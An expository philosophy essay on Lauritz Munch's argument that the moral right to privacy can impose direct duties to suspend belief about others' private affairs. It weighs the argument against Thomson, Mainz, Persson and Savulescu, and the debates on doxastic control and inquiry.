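# Lauritz Munch's argument that privacy rights can require us not to believe things about others

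## Privacy rights and the view that they do not govern belief

Most people who accept a moral right to privacy take it to restrict how others find things out about them. Lauritz Aastrup Munch, a philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark, argues that this right can also restrict what others believe, so that one person may violate another's privacy simply by believing something about that person's private affairs. According to his staff page, Munch is an assistant professor who works on ethics, political philosophy and epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

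Munch published the argument in *The Journal of Value Inquiry* in 2021 as "How Privacy Rights Engender Direct Doxastic Duties" ("doxastic" means "having to do with belief"). The article is also part of his doctoral dissertation, *Don't Look* (Munch 2021), which lists it as "How the Right to Privacy Engenders Direct Doxastic Duties". The dissertation says the conclusion holds only if certain disputed claims in epistemology are true, including the claim that people have enough control over their beliefs for duties to apply to those beliefs.

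Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two American legal scholars, proposed a legal right to privacy in 1890 in response to snapshot cameras and an intrusive press. Philosophers took a serious interest in the subject only in the 1970s. They were mostly concerned with a moral right, which a person may have whether or not any law recognises it. Such a right is a claim against other people that gives them duties. In an example from Pomona College's teaching notes on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, if you own a watch, others have a duty not to take it without your permission. In Thomson's view, they also have a duty not to look at it while it is in your house, although by wearing it in the street you tacitly permit anyone to look. The right to privacy likewise limits how others may acquire or handle information about you. In a standard example, which Munch also uses in *What We Owe Past Selves*,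 a diary writer's right to privacy may explain why it is wrong to read the diary against the writer's will.

### Losing privacy and violating it

Privacy is one thing and the right to it another, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart. Most philosophical accounts treat privacy as a relation between two people and a piece of information. The general form that Munch gives amounts to this:

*A has privacy about P with respect to B exactly when B lacks a certain relation, Z, to P.*

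Here A and B are people and P is some content, for instance that A has epilepsy. Because the definition makes privacy relative to B, A can lack privacy about the epilepsy with respect to a doctor and still have it with respect to everyone at work.

Philosophers disagree about what can count as P. Many allow only information about an identifiable person, such as "Lauritz showers at eight" but not "somebody showers at eight". Munch sees no need for this limit because he thinks an airport scanner that shows travellers' naked bodies could violate their privacy even if nobody knew who they were.

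The relation Z matters more here. Z could be the relation of "having" the information, but that word is ambiguous. Someone with an unread book in their pocket has the information in one sense, but in another sense does not have it until they read the book. The cases that privacy theorists discuss suggest that they mean the second sense, which concerns what goes on in B's head. This leads to the *epistemic account* of privacy, on which A loses privacy about P when B comes to believe P with justification. Munch relies on this account in the dissertation but does not treat it as beyond doubt. Many of its defenders add that P must be true, because they think nobody can lose privacy about a falsehood.

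A privacy loss in this sense is a descriptive fact, whereas a privacy violation is a wrong, the breach of someone's right. The patient who tells a doctor about the epilepsy loses some privacy with respect to the doctor, but nobody has wronged the patient, so a loss is not enough for a violation. Whether a violation always involves a loss is harder to settle, and Munch uses a case called Shower to show why. A secretly watches B in the shower. A has permissibly seen B naked before and already knows what B's body looks like. On the epistemic account, B loses no privacy about this, because A acquires no new justified belief about it. Yet A seems to violate B's right to privacy. A similar difficulty arises when someone steals a videotape of B naked, learns everything there is to learn from it, and watches it again the next day.

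One can respond by denying that a violation requires a loss. Munch found this acceptable in 2021, but conceded that if the wrong does not depend on any change in B's privacy, it is unclear why it is a violation of privacy and not of something else. The alternative, which Munch and Mainz choose in *To Believe, or Not to Believe* (2023), is to revise the account of privacy so that B does lose some in the shower. On what they call the Hybrid View, a person has privacy if and only if nobody else forms a warranted (that is, justified) belief about the person's private matters and nobody else perceives them, so either a warranted belief or a perception is enough for a loss.

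Their main case for adding perception is called Defeat. B X-rays A's safe and sees a nude photograph of A inside. B is drunk and knows that drink has often made B hallucinate, so B mistakes the photograph for a hallucination. B forms no belief about what A looks like naked, or even about what is in the safe, yet A still seems to have lost privacy.

A defender of the epistemic account might say that A loses privacy whenever B gains justification for a belief, even if B never forms it. Munch and Mainz reply that B may not have gained even that. If B has strong but misleading evidence of hallucinating, B would not be justified in trusting the image, yet A's loss seems just as real. Some readers may not share this intuition, since A's secret could seem fairly safe with someone who takes it for a drunken vision. Shower gives independent support, however. Munch and Mainz hold that perception lasts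 only as long as an external stimulus causes and sustains it. A person who looks away from a bird stops perceiving it but may still believe that it is there. The watcher in Shower therefore enters a new perceptual state with every look, however much the watcher already knew, and on the Hybrid View each look can be a new loss of privacy.

Munch and Mainz's revision keeps the view that a warranted belief is sufficient for a loss of privacy. In their example, C tells B that A has a mental illness, B justifiably believes it, and A thereby loses privacy with respect to B, although B has perceived nothing of A's condition. On both the epistemic account and the Hybrid View, B's belief itself reduces A's privacy, but neither account implies that B has done wrong by believing it. Munch has since argued, in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, that the US National Security Agency might have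 violated people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy, and he ties the right to protection against certain forms of inquiry.

### Belief, and duties about belief

Philosophers call belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment *doxastic attitudes*. Suppose someone walks past a colleague's desk and sees a letter from a hospital. They may come to believe that the colleague is ill, disbelieve it (take it to be false), or suspend judgment, which means considering the question and neither believing nor disbelieving. Someone who has never wondered about the colleague's health also has no belief about it, but is not suspending judgment. Ranalli, in *Suspensive Wronging*, describes suspension as an attitude of indecision towards a question, and discusses rival views on whether it is an attitude of its own kind, an attitude about one's other attitudes, or a matter of credence (degree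 of confidence).

Credence is a degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1. The passer-by might have a credence of 0.7 that the colleague is ill without being ready to say so outright. Even if the credence is 0.95, the colleague may be in perfect health. Outright belief differs from credence in that it commits a person to an answer. How the two are related is contested, and Munch does not try to settle the question.

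The passer-by might owe the colleague a duty not to open the letter or ask around the office about it. This is an *indirect* duty about belief, because it forbids an act and affects belief only because the act would supply evidence. A duty not to believe that the colleague is ill is a *direct* doxastic duty, because it governs the belief itself. A person can breach either duty without breaching the other. Someone who leaves the letter alone but sees the clinic's name on the envelope, and concludes that the colleague is ill, breaches only the direct duty. Someone who opens the letter, finds an invitation to a charity run and draws no conclusion about anyone's health breaches only the indirect one.

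A direct duty of this kind would also differ from the familiar advice to believe only what the evidence supports. The envelope may be excellent evidence, so if the passer-by ought to suspend judgment anyway, the reason must be something the passer-by owes the colleague, which makes the duty a moral one. The idea of a moral duty about what to believe is not odd in itself. The philosopher Chase B. Wrenn goes further and argues that people may have duties to believe, disbelieve or withhold judgment, but that purely evidential considerations never ground them. On that view, all the duties that philosophers have called epistemic are really moral duties. Munch has an influential opponent on the separate question of whether *privacy* can be the source of such a duty.

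### Thomson's denial

Later writers on privacy still start from Judith Jarvis Thomson's "The Right to Privacy" (1975). Thomson defends the deflationary thesis that the right to privacy is a cluster of rights people have anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out rights to property and to bodily security. Someone who looks at your watch in your house infringes a right you have as its owner. Someone who trains an X-ray device on your walls to watch you infringes your right not to be looked at, which you waive by walking down the street but not by sitting at home. Thomson sees no further right to privacy that would explain these rights.

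Thomson argues that a man's right to privacy can be violated by looking at him or listening to him, but not by merely knowing something about him. Munch wants to revise this distinction. In the passage he quotes, her reason is that "none of us has a right over any fact" that others shall not know it. Thomson also rejects the view that privacy consists in control over access to oneself. She objects that, on this view, a neighbour would violate someone's privacy merely by acquiring an X-ray device, even before using it. For Thomson, therefore, looking can violate the right to privacy, but neither the power to look nor the resulting knowledge does.

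Thomson treats gossip the same way. She imagines acquaintances who trade very personal information about you, which they got without infringing your rights and share without breaking a confidence. Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* reproduces her conclusion that they violate none of your rights. If people may share such information, it would be surprising if they had to refrain from believing it.

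Many other writers share Thomson's assumption about knowledge, but Munch observes that few have explicitly defended it. The assumption is natural, though, given the acts that privacy theorists usually treat as possible violations, which Munch collects in the dissertation. People may violate privacy by acquiring evidence in certain ways, as when A X-rays B's safe and reads the result. They may also do so by passing evidence on, as when A tells B something private about a third person, or by deceiving someone into giving evidence away, as when A hides in the shrubbery of a public park and B, thinking nobody else is near, tells a friend a secret. Munch does not offer the list as complete, and he is unsure whether the park example is a separate kind of case or just a case of acquiring evidence by a trick. Either way, all of these acts move evidence or information from one place to another, and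 the wrong lies in how someone moves it.

Focusing on how information travels also seems to put the blame in the right place. Munch gives the example of a person who has promised to keep a secret and blurts it out without noticing that someone else can hear. The speaker has done wrong, but it would be harsh to say that the other person committed a violation merely by hearing the secret.

But the example shows only that a person may receive evidence innocently, which is different from believing what it supports. The person who overhears the secret may still accept it, reject it or leave the question open. Each act on the list is complete once the evidence has arrived, so the description of the wrong does not include what the recipient then concludes. Thomson claims that nothing the recipient concludes from the evidence could violate anyone's right to privacy. If she is mistaken, someone who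 obtained the evidence blamelessly could still violate another person's right simply by believing what it supports.

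## The argument from the grounds of privacy to duties about belief

Suppose A and B share an office telephone. B answers a call from a nurse, who mistakes B for A, says that the scan confirms multiple sclerosis, and hangs up before B can correct her. B now has excellent evidence of an illness that A has told nobody at work about, and got it without snooping or tricking anyone. On Thomson's view, B cannot violate A's right to privacy simply by believing the nurse, whereas on Munch's view B may owe it to A not to believe her.

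Munch gets there by asking what makes ordinary privacy violations wrong, such as X-raying someone's safe, and whether the same thing is true of some beliefs. His dissertation summarises the argument without numbering its premises. The following is a reconstruction:

1. Some ground, G, makes it wrong to gather evidence about A's private affairs in certain ways.
2. G is also present when B holds certain beliefs about A's private affairs.
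3. Those beliefs do not differ from the evidence-gathering in any other morally relevant way.
4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, B has a duty to A not to hold those beliefs.
5. So B has a duty to A not to hold those beliefs.

The argument is a modus ponens (if P, then Q; P; therefore Q) in which the first three premises together make up P. It is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 4 relies on a principle Munch calls Parity, that we ought to treat two cases alike if they share certain morally relevant properties and do not differ in any others. Few people will dispute Parity, and the disagreement is over premises 2 and 3. Whether people can control their beliefs bears on premise 3, since it would surely matter morally if they could choose where to point an X-ray device but not what to believe.

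Munch admits that arguments of this type are rarely decisive, because a critic may always find an overlooked difference between the cases. Parity also allows someone who is certain that B does nothing wrong by believing the nurse to conclude that G was never what made snooping wrong. Munch accepts that a follower of Thomson might use his argument in this way. He thinks this would still improve the debate, which has so far relied on an assumption that hardly anyone has defended.

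The argument therefore depends heavily on what G is. Munch assumes that different privacy violations can be wrong for different reasons, partly because he knows of no compelling argument that a single reason covers them all. If he is right, the argument needs only one ground that applies to belief, but it would then show only that the beliefs to which that ground applies are wrong.

### Three grounds of privacy

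One reason to want privacy is that people misuse what they learn. Cressida Gaukroger, whom Munch quotes, mentions identity theft, robbery while the owner is away, and violence from a former partner who has found out where someone lives. Andrei Marmor thinks such fears are mostly separate from concerns about privacy itself, even if they explain why the law protects medical records. Munch disagrees. He thinks prying into someone's affairs can be wrong because of what the intruder might have found and misused, even if the intruder finds nothing. He compares this to T. M. Scanlon's example of a man who buys rat poison intending to kill his wife. The purchase harms nobody, but it is a step in a plan to do harm.

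Evidence about A's illness is dangerous to A largely because somebody may believe it. If B believes the nurse, B may stop recommending A for demanding projects, perhaps without noticing. So if it would be wrong for B to create this risk by searching A's desk, it is hard to see why B may create it by believing the nurse. Few of us would excuse the search on the ground that B need only avoid acting on the resulting belief, so that defence does not seem to excuse believing the nurse either.

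Still, on this account the belief matters only as a cause of harm. Munch himself argues that nobody need worry about privacy from imaginary aliens who are hard-wired not to misuse information. By the same reasoning, A would have no complaint if B were perfectly discreet and fair. Suspending judgment might not help A much either, since B could do so with a credence of 0.95 and still pass A over for the project to be safe. The fear of abuse therefore supports a duty about belief only where believing makes the harm more likely than merely having the evidence or being fairly confident would.

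Marmor himself proposes that the right to privacy rests on our interest in having a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves, and what is ours, to others. In an example Munch discusses, Mary's neighbour Bob wrongs her by manipulating her environment so that she can no longer control whether she shows her painting, or to whom. B, by contrast, has not manipulated anything, and so has done nothing wrong on this version of the right.

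The interest in self-presentation, from which Marmor derives the right, also applies to B's belief. A wants to decide whether B will think of A as someone with multiple sclerosis, and that depends at least as much on what B believes as on what evidence B has. Once B believes the nurse, A can no longer choose whether to break the news, whereas A keeps some of that choice if B leaves the question open. Marmor could reply that he speaks only of a *reasonable* measure of control, and that people cannot reasonably expect to control every conclusion their colleagues draw from their clothes, accents and moods. This seems right as an objection to a general duty, but it is less convincing for something like a diagnosis, which people commonly do expect to announce for themselves. Marmor would therefore need a further reason to limit the right to the way B came by the evidence.

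Munch also defends his own account, which starts from social relationships. James Rachels argued in 1975 that a fact about you is someone else's business if your relationship with them entitles them to know it. For example, your health is your doctor's business, and your salary is your employer's. To explain why this gives other people duties, Munch adds that people who enter a relationship commit themselves to its norms, and so to the view that others in the relevant position ought to follow those norms too. Making such a commitment is an exercise of agency, and respect for it sometimes requires others to restrict what they do. Merely approving of a norm is not enough to make this commitment, so someone who admires the knights' code in a television drama has not committed themselves to it.

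A and B are colleagues. If a colleague's health is none of B's business, B fails to respect A's commitment by searching A's desk. Whether B also fails to respect it by believing the nurse depends on what the norms between colleagues cover. They may cover belief, since Rachels writes of being entitled to *know*, and knowing something ordinarily involves believing it. But they may require only tact, so that B should not ask about the illness, mention it or treat A differently. A colleague who knows and keeps quiet would then have done everything A could ask. Closer relationships seem more demanding. If a friend privately concludes that you lied about where you were last night, you might feel let down even if the friend never mentions it. Respect for relationships can therefore apply directly to a belief, whether or not the belief leads to harm, but only where the relationship has norms about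 belief.

Duties about belief are easier to derive from equality than from privacy. In 2024 Andreas Bengtson and Munch examined what relational egalitarians should believe. Relational egalitarians think that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, and someone who regards a colleague as an inferior arguably fails to do this just by holding that view, however politely they behave. Believing that a colleague has multiple sclerosis doesn't fail in this way, and it would take a norm of privacy to make it wrong.

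### What B would have to do

Munch concludes that the commitments behind the right to privacy at least sometimes give people duties to suspend judgment about others' private affairs. B would not fulfill such a duty by disbelieving the nurse, because B would then still have an opinion about A's health, and one that contradicts the evidence. Munch also writes that people must sometimes avoid "inquiring, mentally speaking", so B should presumably not go back over A's sick days looking for confirmation.

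The duty would apply only if the matter is private and B has no special claim to know it. If A had told B about the diagnosis, A would have waived the right with respect to B, and if B were A's doctor, the illness would be B's business. One of the grounds must also apply to B's belief in particular. If B were perfectly fair-minded and the office's norms required only tact, B might have no such duty under either Munch's account of abuse or his account of relationships.

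Munch allows that people may sometimes violate privacy with good reason, as the police do when they raid a house on reasonable suspicion. If believing something can violate privacy in the way that searching a house can, similar exceptions should apply. The duty not to believe certain things about others would then be *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts for something but stronger reasons can outweigh it. For example, if A and B were roofers who relied on each other's balance, B would have a much better case for forming a view of A's health.

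### Whether the wrong is a violation of privacy

Someone could accept that B wrongs A but deny that B violates A's *privacy*, on the grounds that "privacy violation" just means a wrongful way of acquiring evidence. Munch says he did not consider this objection in the article, but he answers it in the dissertation. He thinks that using the wrong label would at worst make him guilty of "false advertising". He would still have identified a wrong, and one that exists partly because of views that defenders of privacy typically hold.

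The answer works as a defence of the duty, because A has the same complaint against B whatever one calls it. It does concede something to Thomson, since she was writing about the right to privacy. But if B breaches some right of A's by believing the nurse, then Thomson's broader claim that no one has such a right over facts is false.

The proposed definition is also a little strange on the epistemic account of privacy, because it would exclude B's coming to believe the nurse, which is what A's loss of privacy consists in. A loss need not be a wrong, so this is not a contradiction, but the definition needs an argument. Munch's later view that the right protects against certain forms of inquiry may offer the beginnings of one, since B merely answered the telephone.

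### Whether a thought can violate a right

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, doubts that merely having a thought can violate anyone's rights. If a person's racist thoughts cause them to discriminate against someone, the discrimination may violate the victim's rights, but Mainz holds that the thoughts do not. He does not deny that there are duties about belief. A doctor treating a patient, for example, has a duty to form a view about what disease the patient has. But he thinks that the consequences of believing explain many of these duties, and that failing in such a duty does not in itself violate a right to privacy. So Mainz could agree that B ought not to believe the nurse if the belief would lead B to treat A unfairly, but he would deny that the belief itself violates A's right.

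The word "thought" is too broad here, because it covers both having an idea and believing it. The idea that A is ill will cross B's mind as soon as the nurse speaks, and it would be absurd to blame B for that. Munch's conclusion concerns only whether B goes on to believe it. The example of racism is also contentious. As Mainz notes, Mark Schroeder and Rima Basu think that some beliefs can be wrongful in themselves, whatever their causes or effects, and racist beliefs are an obvious candidate.

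Mainz places the burden of proof on those who think inferences in a person's mind can violate rights. This is reasonable, since his is the standard view, but the argument from parity is an attempt to meet that burden. If B's belief damages the same interest as a search of A's desk would, anyone who thinks only the search can violate a right should explain why it matters that the belief is in B's head. Mainz mostly takes the point from the existing literature and says his main argument does not rest on it.

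Perhaps the explanation is a liberal one. Bratu's *How (Not) To Wrong Others with Our Thoughts* raises what its subtitle calls a liberal challenge to the view that we can wrong one another simply by having certain beliefs. Bratu presents it as a distinctly moral challenge, whereas defenders of the view have concentrated on control over belief and on coordination. Munch expects some readers to feel that what goes on in their minds is primarily their own business. He invites them to find fault with his argument or, which he thinks more plausible, to revise the accounts of privacy from which he derives it.

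The feeling deserves some weight, because it is itself close to a concern for privacy. It would count heavily against letting A interrogate B about B's beliefs, or letting an employer punish B for them. However, B can have a moral duty even if nobody is entitled to enforce it or even check whether B complies. To defeat the argument, a liberal would have to show that B's freedom of mind rules out the duty as well as its enforcement.

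### Moral reasons and good evidence

B might grant that A has an interest in keeping the illness private but object that this interest has no bearing on whether A is ill. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, present this difficulty as a two-sided puzzle. Moral considerations do not bear on the truth of a belief, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for holding or not holding it, much as a bribe would be. But considerations that do bear on its truth seem to make the moral ones redundant. If the evidence is poor, B should not believe the nurse anyway. Marušić and White nevertheless want to explain how beliefs can wrong people. They call their approach Strawsonian, after P. F. Strawson, who wrote about resentment and other reactions to how people regard one another.

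In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre deny that a belief can wrong anyone. They begin with a case that seems to show otherwise. You have been successfully fighting a drinking problem, and a colleague spills wine on your sleeve at a reception. At home your partner smells the alcohol and believes that you are drinking again. Enoch and Spectre accept that the belief hurts and that you may expect an apology for it, but they deny that it wrongs you. Munch's argument does not rely on such feelings, because it starts from much less controversial wrongs, such as secretly X-raying a safe. But if no belief can wrong anyone, one of his premises must be false, most likely the claim that there is no further moral difference between believing and gathering evidence.

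In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) distinguishes two ways morality might bear on belief. According to *moral encroachment*, it bears on whether a belief is justified. According to *doxastic wronging*, it bears on belief because beliefs are central to our relationships. The difference matters for B because moral encroachment offers the simplest way around the puzzle but fits privacy badly.

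Moral encroachment handles stereotyping rather well. Enoch and Spectre also describe an upscale gathering at which you are the only non-white guest and almost all the catering staff are non-white. Another guest concludes from this that you are a waiter. A defender of moral encroachment can hold that the guest needs more evidence than usual, because the mistake would be demeaning, and that the make-up of the catering staff is not enough. On this view, the guest should have suspended judgment, and morality has not required anyone to ignore good evidence.

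B's evidence, by contrast, concerns A in particular, comes from someone in a position to know, and is correct. One could raise the standard of justification so high that even the nurse's word fell short, but that would remove the reason for raising it. On both the epistemic account and the Hybrid View, B's belief reduces A's privacy only if it is justified, so if A's interest in privacy made the belief unjustified, the belief would no longer reduce A's privacy. A defender of encroachment could avoid this by saying that a belief reduces privacy whenever strong evidence supports it, justified or not. Even then, some evidence would presumably be strong enough to meet the higher standard, and A would want privacy just as much in that case.

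A duty not to stereotype can therefore often be understood as a duty to be careful with weak evidence, and the guest at the party can complain that somebody got them wrong. A can't make that complaint, since B would be right. A would have to say that it was not up to B to settle the matter. This complaint is closer to what Basu calls doxastic wronging, and to Munch's own account of relationships, but it leaves B with a moral reason that has nothing to do with whether A is ill.

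Munch could answer that B only has to suspend judgment, and that people sometimes try to do this for reasons unrelated to the truth. For example, an examiner who half recognises the handwriting on an anonymous exam may try not to work out whose it is, so they can mark it fairly. But if the handwriting is unmistakable, the examiner will probably know whose exam it is and try to mark it as if they did not. Perhaps B can do no more than this for A, in which case B's duty concerns how to use the belief and not whether to have it.

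## Whether we can control belief, and whether the duty concerns inquiry instead

The examiner who cannot help recognising the handwriting points to a second problem for Munch. Even if A's interest in privacy were an excellent reason for B to suspend judgment, B might be unable to do so. According to a commonly endorsed principle, "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. This gives Thomson's followers a short argument:

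1. If B has a duty to suspend judgment about whether A has multiple sclerosis, then B can suspend judgment about it.
2. Nobody can believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment at will.
3. So B has no such duty.

The second premise is *doxastic involuntarism*. The conclusion follows only if "can" in the first premise means "can at will", so Munch could reply either that B can control belief at will or that a weaker form of control is enough.

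### The case for involuntarism

The American philosopher William Alston made the best-known case for involuntarism in 1988. He asked readers whether they could start to believe, just by deciding to, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. If offered a large reward, they might say it or act as if it were true, but they would not believe it. Alston was arguing against the idea that a justified belief is one a person is permitted to hold. His objection was that it makes little sense to permit or forbid what nobody chooses. The same difficulty arises for a moral duty about belief.

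Alston distinguished several kinds of control, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* describes two of them. People have direct control over what they can do right away by an act of will, such as imagining a pink elephant. They have "non-basic immediate control" over actions such as opening a door or turning on a light, which also depend on conditions outside them. People sometimes have this second kind of control over a belief. For example, B can come to believe that the office light is on by switching it on. But this works by changing the facts, so B cannot use it to stop believing that A is ill, because B cannot cure A.

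Persson and Savulescu (2022) go further in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*. They define a right to privacy as a right that others not acquire information we reserve for ourselves and a select few, and they argue that no such right is possible. We can have rights against certain *means* of getting information, such as searching a desk, and certain *uses* of it, such as blackmailing the desk's owner, because these are actions. On their view, acquiring the information is not an action. The world causes a person to be in a certain internal state, and Persson and Savulescu cannot see how anyone could owe it to others not to undergo that.

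Persson and Savulescu compare belief with emotion. A frightened person can usually keep from running away but cannot keep their heart from pounding. They accept that it is morally bad to take pleasure in someone's suffering, and that people may gradually rid themselves of such feelings, but they think that doing so goes beyond the call of duty. That conclusion seems too hasty, because a task can take years and still be required, as paying off a mortgage is. Still, a duty to work on one's feelings is a duty to make an effort, not to have particular feelings, so a similar duty about belief would only be indirect.

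The argument works best for perception. Someone with open eyes cannot help seeing what is in front of them, and closing their eyes gives them only indirect control. B could not help hearing the nurse either. But hearing her, coming to believe her and continuing to believe her are three different things. Persson and Savulescu once defined the supposed right so that it covered sustaining beliefs as well as acquiring them, in a passage quoted in Lundgren's *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy* (2021). Their description of a person who passively undergoes an effect fits acquiring a belief better than keeping it for months. B may therefore have some control over the belief, though none of this shows that B does.

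Persson and Savulescu also argue from God's omniscience. Christians believe that God knows everything about them, yet they do not accuse God of violating their privacy. This argument, if it works, is especially a problem for Munch, because he thinks a mere belief can violate privacy. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, answers that the argument needs God's existence to be at least possible, which Persson and Savulescu have not shown. He adds that a perfectly good God who could limit this knowledge would do so wherever the right to privacy required it, so any remaining knowledge would show only that other considerations can override the right. Munch could also say, following Rachels, that our lives may well be God's business.

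### Munch's concession

Munch grants that his view requires "some sufficient amount of direct doxastic control" to be compatible with "ought implies can". He does not claim to have refuted involuntarism, and he says he offers little defence of this premise beyond what the article contains, because his subject is the morality of privacy and it would be pretentious to suppose that he could advance the debate in epistemology. He also wonders in passing whether forming and sustaining a belief counts as an act. Elsewhere, discussing predictions people make in their heads, he considers the objection that we often lack the control to avoid making them, and replies that it seems too strong to say we never have it.

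That reply is reasonable, but it does not show that B has a duty. If people control some of their beliefs but not others, B has the duty only if B controls this one.

Munch recognises that a defender of Thomson could also reject his conclusion and infer that one of his premises is false, on the grounds that people have no direct control over their attitudes and so have no duties to suspend judgment. The defender could still agree with Munch about what is wrong with searching desks, because control may itself be the morally relevant difference between searching and believing. The defender could then accept everything Munch says about abuse, self-presentation and relationships, and would also have an argument for the distinction between looking and knowing.

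This reversed argument is only as strong as involuntarism, which is controversial. It may also miss why Thomson's view appeals to people. Munch suspects that many of us would find purely mental predictions permissible even if we always had full control over them. Suppose B could drop the belief about A's illness at will. Someone who thinks B would then owe it to A to drop it disagrees with Munch only about whether we control our beliefs, while someone who thinks B may still keep it must have another objection, perhaps the liberal one that B's mind is B's own business.

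### What kind of control would be enough

Some philosophers deny that duties require control at will. According to *doxastic compatibilism*, roughly, people control their beliefs in the sense that matters if those beliefs respond to reasons. B believes the nurse because she seems to be in a position to know, and would stop believing her if she rang back to say she had read out the wrong file. A nervous tic does not respond to reasons, which may be why we criticise people for jumping to conclusions but not for twitching.

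This kind of control concerns the belief itself, so it could support direct duties. But B's belief responds to evidence about A's health, and A's wish for privacy is not such evidence. If A said "please don't believe that about me", B might feel ashamed but would probably go on believing it. Responsiveness to evidence therefore supports a duty to judge carefully. It would support a duty to suspend judgment despite good evidence only if beliefs could also respond to moral reasons, which is the puzzle Marušić and White describe.

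Self-deception suggests that beliefs sometimes respond to something other than evidence. Odoj, in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, uses it to defend a form of doxastic freedom that includes the ability to have done otherwise. A man who refuses to believe that his business is failing seems to hold his view partly because he needs it. But he is unlikely to deceive himself if he keeps his motive clearly in mind. B's motive would be that A is entitled to keep the illness private, and B could hardly think of that without thinking of the illness.

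A better reply for Munch is that suspending judgment differs from believing. Alston's example involves believing something against the evidence, whereas Munch asks B only to leave a question open. B might be able to do this where the evidence permits more than one attitude. The view that evidence can do so is called *epistemic permissivism*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it among the defences of voluntarism. Suppose that B never took the nurse's call but has noticed a clinic's name on an envelope, several absences on Thursdays and a new walking stick. One sensible person might conclude that A is seriously ill, and another might think it too early to say. Perhaps B can decide to suspend judgment, as the second person does.

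If so, B controls the attitude itself, and the duty can still apply to it directly. Such cases also suit Munch's argument because the evidence is good enough to justify the belief, so B would reduce A's privacy by forming it, but not so good that B would be irrational to withhold it. But the duty would be narrow. It would not apply to the nurse's call, which leaves B no room to withhold belief. A would thus have a claim against B's reasonable guess but not against B's near-certainty, which is surely the greater loss of privacy. An involuntarist could also deny that B decides what to believe even in the case of the walking stick. On that view, B either is or is not convinced, and can decide at most whether to say so.

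B has much clearer control over what to think about. Persson and Savulescu allow that paying special attention to information, or trying to suppress it, is a mental act. When A's illness comes to mind, B can go back to work. Salmieri and Bayer (2013) argue in *How We Choose Our Beliefs* that Alston falsely assumes that choosing a belief means assenting to a specific content. If they are right, people might be responsible for beliefs they didn't pick one at a time, for example because they chose to think hard or to be lazy.

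That would be important for responsibility in general, but the duty Munch describes is specifically a duty not to believe that A has multiple sclerosis. B could stop thinking about A's health altogether and still believe this, just as people still believe that Paris is the capital of France when they are thinking about something else. Control over attention therefore leaves B with only an indirect duty.

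### A duty to investigate further

If B can control only what B does before and after forming a belief, perhaps the duty concerns those activities. *Do Your Homework!*, an article for *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, defends a "degree of inquiry right", which is a right that other people investigate up to a certain threshold before they settle on a belief that would damage our interests. The article relies on Joseph Raz's theory of rights, according to which a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. The relevant interests include reputation, relationships and the well-being of one's social group. If we hear a rumour that a colleague was once caught driving drunk, we are allowed to end up believing it, but we owe it to the colleague not to believe it on the strength of the rumour alone. The higher the stakes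 for the colleague, the more we have to investigate.

The article presents a duty about inquiry as a way around the problem of control, since people can generally choose whether to open or close an inquiry. It returns to the recovering drinker whose partner smells wine on a sleeve. If the partner cannot help concluding that the drinking has started again, forming the belief is no more wrong than a muscle reflex, but failing to reopen the question afterwards is wrong. People can reopen a question even when they are confident of the answer, as when someone who is sure that vaccines do not cause autism reads an article that claims they do.

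But if B closes the question of A's health simply by coming to believe that A is ill, B has no more control over closing it than over believing. B can, however, control whether to investigate further, so this duty is also indirect.

A duty to inquire is also the wrong duty for protecting privacy, since A does not want B to ring the hospital to make sure. *Do Your Homework!* suggests that the degree of inquiry right may derive from a right to privacy, but acknowledges this worry in a note. It tentatively answers that once something is out in the open, others should either ignore it or be certain that they are correct. But A would want B to ignore it even if B could easily become certain. The nurse's word may also already meet the threshold, as a video of the colleague at the wheel, boasting of being drunk, does in the article's example. The right fits the case of the party guest whom somebody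 mistakes for a waiter much better than it fits A's.

### A duty not to inquire

Munch's later account of the right to privacy restricts inquiry instead of demanding more of it. He developed it in response to what he calls the *alignment challenge*, which is to explain how someone can violate a person's right to privacy without affecting the person's privacy. In 2013, for example, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet and telephone data on a vast scale through a programme called PRISM. Nobody at the agency looked at most of the data. On the epistemic account, most people therefore lost no privacy, and Kevin Macnish concluded that the agency mostly did not violate their right to privacy either. Munch and others find it intuitive that it did, or at least could have.

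Munch gives two smaller examples. In one, Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house but never looks at the footage. In the other, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about Linda. The Hybrid View might deal with the diary, because Shoshana perceives what Linda wrote, but it does not help with the footage, which nobody watches.

Munch proposes that every violation of a person's right to privacy is a form of inquiry. To inquire, a person must have an attitude, such as curiosity, directed at answering some question, and must take steps towards the answer. Someone who looks up at the sky only to stretch a sore neck is not inquiring into the weather. Barrack has started an inquiry without finishing it, and Shoshana has carried one out badly. A woman who buys an X-ray device to spy on her neighbour but never uses it has only acquired the means to inquire,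 so Munch can agree with Thomson that she has not yet violated anyone's right. Inquiry is necessary for a violation but not sufficient, which leaves open what makes some inquiries wrong.

Munch loosens the condition to deal with an example from Marmor. Bob is playing with an X-ray machine and aims it at what he thinks is a bare wall in Mary's house. He is not trying to find anything out, yet he seems to violate Mary's right inadvertently. Munch replies that Bob takes steps that *could* form part of an inquiry, so his conduct belongs in the same general category.

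Lundgren (2026) argues in *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* that we must reject the inquiry account and that the challenge behind it has a simple solution. His solution is that people can violate the right to privacy by actions that substantially risk diminishing someone's privacy, and he thinks the same is true of other values and the rights that protect them. For example, a surgeon who operates while drunk plausibly wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. An agency that stores millions of people's messages might wrong them in a similar way even if nobody reads them. Lundgren also thinks we can learn little about the nature of privacy or the right to it from verdicts about such cases.

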